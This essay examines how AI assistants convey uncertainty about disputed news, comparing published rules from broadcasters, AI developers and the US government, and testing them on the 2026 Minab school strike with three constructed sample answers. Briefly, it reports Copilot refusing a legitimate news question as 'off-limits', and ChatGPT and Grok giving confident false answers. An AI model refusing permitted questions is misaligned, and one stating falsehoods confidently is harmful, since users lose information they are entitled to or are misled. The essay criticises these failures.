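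### Does visible doubt cause harm?

One objection to showing uncertainty is that people may stop trusting reliable information as well. General warnings can have this effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on health questions in which 384 people saw messages about the risks of language models and 116 did not. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the messages and 3.13 without them, but both groups were about equally confident in their decisions about when to rely on a model.

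Lower trust is harmful only if people stop believing things that are true. In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. If a general warning leads a reader to ignore 20 answers at random, the reader avoids 4 wrong answers and loses 16 right ones, on average. If the assistant instead hedges the 20 answers it has most reason to doubt, and 12 of those are wrong, a reader who ignores them avoids 12 wrong answers and loses 8 right ones. This benefit depends on the assistant having some idea of which answers are doubtful.

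By this measure, the 0.16-point fall in trust in Li and Aral's experiment is not necessarily bad. The researchers highlighted claims in orange where they had found conflicting evidence online, so some loss of trust was reasonable. But participants rated the answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether they doubted only the highlighted claims or the rest of the answer too.

Another objection, which also applies to false balance, is that doubt can help the guilty. A 1969 memo from the US tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". An assistant that calls every war crime "disputed" helps those responsible, and readers can't tell its justified hedges from its automatic ones.

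Confident errors cause a different kind of harm because readers who believe them have no reason to check. Examples include ChatGPT's denial that the US had captured Maduro and Grok's false all-clear after the tsunami warning.

These objections are good reasons to avoid general disclaimers and to drop a hedge once the evidence no longer supports it. They don't justify hiding real uncertainty, because the assistant would then have to choose an account it can't support. The best protection against manufactured doubt is to say exactly what is uncertain. A guilty army can exploit "the facts are disputed" much more easily than "Outside investigators agree that a shell hit the hospital, but they haven't established who fired it".

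### What developers still need to test

Developers have reasonable evidence for matching a hedge to the model's confidence, keeping explanations short when the evidence is weak, and giving a range with an uncertain statistic. The evidence for naming sources in the text and putting the verdict first is less direct, and is mainly that people rarely open links and can easily miss a late caution. None of the experiments described here tested whether moving the caution in a chatbot answer to the top changes how readers respond, or whether "according to the defence ministry" makes them more careful than a link to the ministry's statement.

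The experiments also used medical questions, trivia, policy debates and questions that participants chose themselves. None included questions about an ongoing war, and most used models that companies have since replaced. Readers who already support one side may treat a caveat as evidence of bias, and frightened people may skip it.

A developer could test this by randomly giving users different versions of an answer about a disputed event. Some versions might link to the sources and others name them in the text, with the caution at the top for half the users and at the end for the rest. Trust ratings alone would be a poor measure, since users may trust an answer that doesn't deserve it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that also logs whether people follow links or run their own searches. Researchers should also ask users the next day what happened, who says so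 and what nobody knows yet. Who says so matters most, because a user may remember "a gas leak" but forget that the claim came from the government.

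## What the written rules ask for, applied to one disputed strike

AI developers, broadcasters and the US government have published rules that cover disputed facts. The rules have much in common, but they can lead to different answers about the same missile strike.

### What the rules say

The broadcasters' rules are the most detailed. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sets out what the BBC and the EBU expect from an answer to a news question. The answer should be accurate, give the necessary context (including how certain each statement is), separate opinion from fact and support its key claims with sources. The toolkit also lists 38 ways answers fail, most with examples from the EBU's tests.

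Several of these failures concern disputed events. When asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity gave claims from both sides of the war without saying which side had made each one. Leaving out an important view or presenting a weak view as equal to a strong one is also a failure. An assistant may cite a party to a dispute, but it has to disclose that party's interest. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini used two pages from the Kremlin and one from a Russian embassy without disclosing their interest.

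Refusing a legitimate news question also counts as a failure. For example, Copilot declined to discuss a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients because the topic was "off-limits".

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty". Under the first, a model should describe the significant views on a question and how well the evidence supports each. Users can override that rule. The second is a guideline, which is easier to override.

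Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which is the company's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among the document's honesty properties. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even when a government body takes a different position. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid false balance and speak plainly when the evidence is clear.

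The US government's rules come from a July 2025 executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. One of its two "unbiased AI" principles requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other requires them to be politically neutral.

| Rules | Which sources count | When to give a verdict | How to show doubt | Official statements |
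|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Relevant ones that readers can check, with any partisan interest disclosed | Not specified, but the answer must show how strong each view is | Match the certainty of the wording to the facts | Attribute them, and don't repeat them as fact |
| OpenAI | Reliable ones | When the facts support one | Mention doubt that could affect what the user does | Weigh them by their factual support |
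| Anthropic | Claude should be sceptical of unreliable websites | When the evidence is clear | Match confidence to the evidence | The evidence can outweigh them |
| US government | "Reliable" ones, not defined | Not specified | Acknowledge it when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Not specified |

xAI has published instructions for Grok on the software site GitHub. In July 2025 they told Grok to find sources representing all parties when it analysed current events, and to assume that subjective views from the media were biased.

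### Where the rules conflict

The most problematic word in the US order is "reliable". If a president's statement counts as reliable information, a government can make any fact count as uncertain by denying it. If only well-supported statements count, the order requires much the same as Anthropic's constitution. This ambiguity is awkward because the government that wrote the order is sometimes a party to the dispute.

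The rules also differ on how an assistant should give its own view. Anthropic wants a plain statement when the evidence is clear. The EBU's toolkit requires assistants to label their own judgements and lists an over-confident tone as a failure. It cites an evaluator who thought Perplexity was too opinionated in stating that Donald Trump had "already escalated" a trade war. An assistant can often satisfy both by giving its verdict and the evidence together.

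OpenAI's rules give users more choice. A user who asks for only the Iranian government's case can have it, as long as the assistant doesn't lie. The toolkit's criteria apply to every news answer, with no exception for such requests. Assistants have good reason to let people read one side's argument, but they should say in the answer that it gives only that side, because someone who sees a screenshot of it won't know what was asked.

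xAI's instruction about the media could do real damage in a closed country. Foreign news organisations may be the only ones there that have evidence and no stake in the outcome. The instruction covers subjective views, and an analysis of satellite pictures isn't one, but a model could easily apply it to both.

None of these rules says how much evidence a verdict needs. That gap matters most in the days when evidence is still arriving.

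### Who hit the school in Minab?

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is a good test of the rules. Matching the photograph of the graves to a map did not settle the harder question of who had destroyed the school.

The same day, Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei accused the US and Israel of targeting the school, and a health ministry spokesman blamed an "enemy's missile strike", according to *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026), a fact check by the US site PolitiFact. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, told The New York Times it was looking into reports of civilian harm. By 2 March, neither the US nor Israel had accepted responsibility.

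On 28 February a Telegram account called Radio Gilan posted that a missile from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had hit the school, and that the Guards had announced it was a mistake. Posts on X then used screenshots as proof that Iran had "confessed", and one of them had 5.6 million views by the afternoon of 2 March. Ramirez Uribe found no official statement, state media report or news story in which Iran took responsibility, and rated the claim false. That didn't show that Iran was innocent, and she also wrote that it wasn't clear who had fired the missile.

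Independent evidence began to appear in the first week. On 5 March The New York Times published an analysis that found the school had suffered severe damage at about the time US forces were attacking the Guards' naval base next to it (summarised in Raw Story's *'Unconscionable'*). Three days later Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency uploaded a video that, according to experts consulted by Reuters, appears to show an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting near the school. *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Reuters confirmed the location by matching the buildings, trees, utility poles, wall and roads to satellite images. The US is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026).

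President Trump blamed Iran anyway. "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran," he told reporters, according to Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster. He also wrongly suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. When a reporter later asked why he was the only official in his administration blaming Iran, he replied, "Because I just don't know enough about it," and said he would accept the results of the military's investigation.

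On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the investigation had preliminarily found the US responsible. Two US officials told The Intercept the same thing, according to its *Pentagon Report* (2026), published that day. Another official also told NPR, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The reported cause was outdated targeting data. The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that the White House said only that the investigation was continuing and that the US "does not target civilians". That statement is about intent, and a country that hit a school by mistake could also make it, so an assistant shouldn't present it as a denial of responsibility.

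The reports of the preliminary finding all rest on one investigation. The satellite pictures and the video are separate evidence.

The official US position has changed little since. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that in late June Trump said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". By October the investigation had been nearly complete for months. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the 3 November elections. It still hadn't appeared by early December.

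Iran's position has not changed either. On 27 November its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, held the US and Israel responsible, according to *‘We will never forget’* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has also submitted evidence to courts in the US and four European countries, according to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). Legal scholars outside Iran now take the US role as their starting point. In mid-November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the attack had broken the laws of war.

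### How many people died?

The reported death toll changed in a more confusing way, partly because the highest figures are not the latest and the latest are not the best documented. The table includes two sources not yet mentioned: a Reuters report from 19 May (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026) and Press TV's *Iran vows to neither forgive nor forget as trial probes US massacre* (2026), which covered a trial in Iran in November.

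| Date of the figure | Dead | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | At least 108 | Hospital doctors, according to a Minab resident who later spoke to the Associated Press |
| 1 March | About 150 | Iranian state media |
| Soon afterwards | 168 | Iranian state media |
| 11 March | At least 165, or at least 175 | OPB and The Intercept |
| Early April | 156 | The prosecutor in Minab, according to DeCamp |
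| 19 May | More than 175 | Iranian officials, according to Stewart and Zengerle |
| By 2 July | 157 to 168 | Airwars, according to the Associated Press |
| 24 November | 168 | Press TV |

The rise from 108 to about 150 is unsurprising, since rescuers were searching the rubble and the doctors had warned that their count was probably too low. The fall to 156 looks like a correction. The prosecutor described 156 as the final toll and broke it down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

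An assistant would be wrong to report 168 just because it is the newest number. Press TV was repeating a figure from the first days of the war, which had since become a symbol. Iran's football team wore "#168" pins on arriving at the World Cup, and the country's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". State media therefore had a reason to keep using the figure after the prosecutor had announced a lower one. The prosecutor is also an Iranian official, but his figure is more believable because it didn't help the campaign.

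Airwars, a research group in London, provides the best outside check. It spent months identifying victims from public material and found the names of 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its total is only one higher than the prosecutor's, but it lists three more children and fewer parents, and the prosecutor's total includes the unborn child. The three additional children could be the three who are missing and presumed dead, but nobody has confirmed this.

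The prosecutor's breakdown also corrects early reports that called the building a girls' school, a detail hardly anyone had disputed. Boys and girls both studied there, in separate classes, and 73 of the 120 pupils on his list were boys.

### An answer for the first evening

The three answers below are constructed examples, and no assistant produced them. Each replies to the question "Who bombed the school in Minab?" using what was public at the time. The first is for 9 p.m. in Iran on 28 February:

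> As of 9 p.m. in Iran, I have found no independent evidence of who carried out the reported strike on a school in Minab. Iran's government says a missile hit a girls' school and killed dozens of people, and it blames the US and Israel. Neither country has accepted responsibility. US Central Command says it is looking into reports of civilian harm. A post on Telegram claims that Iran's Revolutionary Guards admitted hitting the school by mistake, but I can't find any such statement from the Guards or the government.

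| Clause | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "no independent evidence of who carried out…" | Asserted | It describes the assistant's own search and gives the time |
| "the reported strike" | Partly open | On the first evening, the main account came from one party to the war |
| "a girls' school", "dozens" and the blame | Attributed to Iran | Only an interested party had said so |
| "looking into reports" | Attributed to the US military | It neither admits nor denies anything |
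| The confession | Attributed to a Telegram post, with the result of a check | A real confession would have been strong evidence, so the missing statement matters |

Attributing the words "girls' school" meant the sentence was still true after the prosecutor published his list, though the attribution might have seemed fussy that evening.

The answer meets most of the EBU's criteria. It identifies who is speaking and doesn't refuse the question. It also satisfies the US order because it states that reliable information is incomplete. The Telegram post is harder to judge because two of the toolkit's criteria conflict. Relying on sources with no proper editorial control counts as a failure, so an assistant might delete the answer's last sentence. But omitting a detail also counts as a failure if it leaves the reader misled, and someone who had seen the post would be misled if the answer ignored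 it.

Repeating a rumour can introduce it to people who hadn't heard it, so an assistant asked a general question such as "What happened in Minab today?" could reasonably have left out the fake confession on the first evening. But this user asked who was responsible, and the confession was a false answer to that question, so the assistant should address it.

### An answer for the second week

This answer is for 13 March:

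> The evidence points to the US. Satellite images suggest that a precision strike hit the school at about the same time as strikes on the Iranian naval base next to it. A video from Iran's Mehr News Agency, whose location Reuters has confirmed, appears to show a US Tomahawk missile landing nearby, and no other country in this war has Tomahawks. US officials have told reporters that a preliminary military investigation found the US responsible, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed this. President Trump first blamed Iran and now says he will accept the investigation's result. News reports give the death toll as at least 165 or at least 175, but no outside group has confirmed either figure.

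The opening sentence now gives a qualified verdict. "Points to" expresses the assistant's own judgement, and the next three sentences give the basis for it. The answer no longer calls the strike "reported", because satellite images had shown the damage. It still attributes the investigation's finding to unnamed officials, because nobody outside the government could read it.

An answer needs both "appears to show" and "nearby". Experts identified the missile from a video, which shows it landing near the school but doesn't show the missile that destroyed the classrooms. Saying "video shows a Tomahawk hitting the school" would go further than the evidence. The footage came from an Iranian news agency, but that is less of a concern because Reuters checked the location.

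The answer no longer includes the false confession, which PolitiFact had debunked eleven days earlier. Repeating it would only have made the answer longer. If the user had mentioned it, the assistant should have said it was false.

The EBU's rules and Anthropic's constitution would probably lead to different opening sentences:

| Rule | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Label the assistant's own judgement | "Based on the reports I found, the US was probably responsible, though the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it." |
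| Speak plainly when the evidence is clear | "The US very probably hit the school." |

Both are defensible. The first makes clear whose judgement it is, and the second is easier to remember. "The evidence points to the US" is a compromise, but it indicates only which way the evidence leans, not how likely the claim is. An assistant that uses it should follow it immediately with the evidence.

The xAI instruction might have produced a worse answer, because a model that treated all media reports as biased would have had to discount the satellite and video analysis. That would have left it with only Iran's accusation and Trump's opinion.

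### An answer for December

This answer is for 5 December 2026:

> A US missile hit the school. Satellite images and video point to the US, and officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation have told reporters that it reached the same conclusion. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and in June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Iran's president blames Israel as well as the US, but I found no evidence that an Israeli missile hit the school. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. The research group Airwars has named 157 victims, including 123 children, and says up to 168 people may have died. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards base and had once been part of it. US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, but I found no published report that would let outsiders check that explanation.

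The first sentence is now a plain assertion. The evidence passes the test described earlier for deciding a factual dispute, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any single item. The satellite images and the investigation would still point to the US if the Mehr video were fake, and the images and the video would remain if the leaks were wrong. The officials' account has also become more detailed. One official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the information hadn't reached enough of the people who chose targets. Nobody has produced evidence of an Iranian missile in the nine months since the strike.

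| Subject | 28 February | 13 March | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school | Not known | The evidence points to the US | The US |
| What the US says | It is looking into reports | Trump blamed Iran, then deferred to the investigation | It hasn't accepted responsibility |
| The confession | Mentioned and doubted | Left out | Left out |
| Deaths | "Dozens", according to Iran | At least 165 or 175, unconfirmed | 156 on one count, 157 to 168 on another |
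| Why it happened | Left out | Left out | Outdated intelligence, according to officials |

The sentence about Israel separates two meanings of "responsible". Pezeshkian may mean that Israel shares the blame because it started the war together with the US. The answer doesn't contradict that political and legal judgement, because it says only that there is no evidence of an Israeli missile.

An assistant should still attribute the explanation for the strike to officials, because the investigation is much better evidence of who fired the missile than of why. Admitting that its forces hit a school goes against a government's interests, but calling the strike a mistake doesn't, since the alternative is that someone chose to hit a school. The details officials have given make their explanation plausible, but an assistant shouldn't state it as fact until others can examine the records.

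For this answer, the US order could be read in two ways:

| Reading of the order | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| The president's statement is reliable information | "It is uncertain who hit the school, because US officials and the president disagree." |
| A statement is reliable only if evidence supports it | "A US missile hit the school." |

The second reading is better because Trump said he hadn't read the report, so his opinion wasn't based on the best evidence his government had. The first sentence would count as false balance under the EBU's toolkit. A developer might still prefer that sentence if federal agencies are its customers, because the order doesn't specify which reading is correct.

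Choosing links for this answer is also difficult. Some of the most detailed reporting came from Bloomberg and The New York Times, which charge readers, and the toolkit advises against sources that users can't open. DeCamp's article is free and summarises Bloomberg's findings, but it appeared on Antiwar.com, a campaigning site that calls the strike a massacre and a war crime. If an assistant links to it, it should write "Bloomberg reported, according to Antiwar.com", because the toolkit recommends naming the source when a report is second-hand or partisan. For most of the claims, it could link to the Associated Press instead.

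### When the developer has an interest

The December answer doesn't mention artificial intelligence, which may have played a part in the strike. Officials have given different accounts of this. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had found an overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to DeCamp.

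The later account deserves more weight because it describes a nearly finished investigation. If a user asks about AI, an assistant should give both accounts with their dates and say that nobody outside the government has seen the report.

Claude would have a conflict of interest in answering that question. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's red lines hadn't been crossed, whether or not the military had used Claude in the strike, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else. The EBU's toolkit requires an answer to disclose the interests of its sources but doesn't mention the company that built the assistant. The toolkit should require the answer to disclose that company's interests too, and one sentence would be enough: "Anthropic,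 which made me, has a stake in this question."

A competitor has an interest as well. A rival company's assistant might gain from making Claude's role sound larger than the evidence shows.

### The strongest objections

The US government could object that the December answer blames it before any official finding has appeared. The officials are anonymous, and Iran's media supplied the video. Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and families were afraid to talk. Some facts are still missing. Nobody has established how many missiles or bombs struck the building, for example, or published a full list of the victims.

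These are good reasons to be careful about the death toll and what happened inside the school, but weaker reasons to be careful about who fired. If evidence exists that could clear the US, the Pentagon has it and has chosen not to release it. According to Amnesty International USA, the US Senate Armed Services Committee has voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he does. An assistant that stayed neutral until the report came out would let one party decide how long the facts remained in dispute.

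A better American objection concerns the base. Stewart and Zengerle report that in May a US commander said the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The December answer mentions the base because a reader who doesn't know about it can't understand how the mistake could have happened. But the commander's wording goes too far. Satellite images show that the school had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Experts told the newspaper that being next to a base, or even inside its grounds, didn't make the school a legitimate target. The phrase "beside a base and once part of it" gives the context without adopting the commander's argument.

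Iran could object that the first answer was unfair. Iran's accusation against the US was correct from the first day, yet the assistant presented it as one party's claim and mentioned a fake confession in the same paragraph. People who read only that answer may have kept thinking that Iran had bombed its own school.

That is a drawback, but the assistant had no good way to avoid it. Iran would very probably have made the same accusation no matter who fired the missile, so an assistant that accepted it on the first evening would have been right by luck. Trusting Iran in the same way in January 2020 would have led it to believe Iran's first account of the airliner. The assistant can update quickly, however, and the March answer should have replaced the first one as soon as the satellite and video evidence was available.

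Iran's other, stronger objection is that "outdated intelligence" is the explanation that suits Washington, and that the word "mistake" can make 156 deaths sound like nobody's fault. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a legal duty in war. A strike can therefore be both unintended and unlawful. A United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes.

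If the user had asked whether the strike was a crime, an answer that gave only the officials' explanation would have failed the EBU's test by omitting a material viewpoint. A fuller answer could add: "US officials call it an error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime, and no court has ruled on that."
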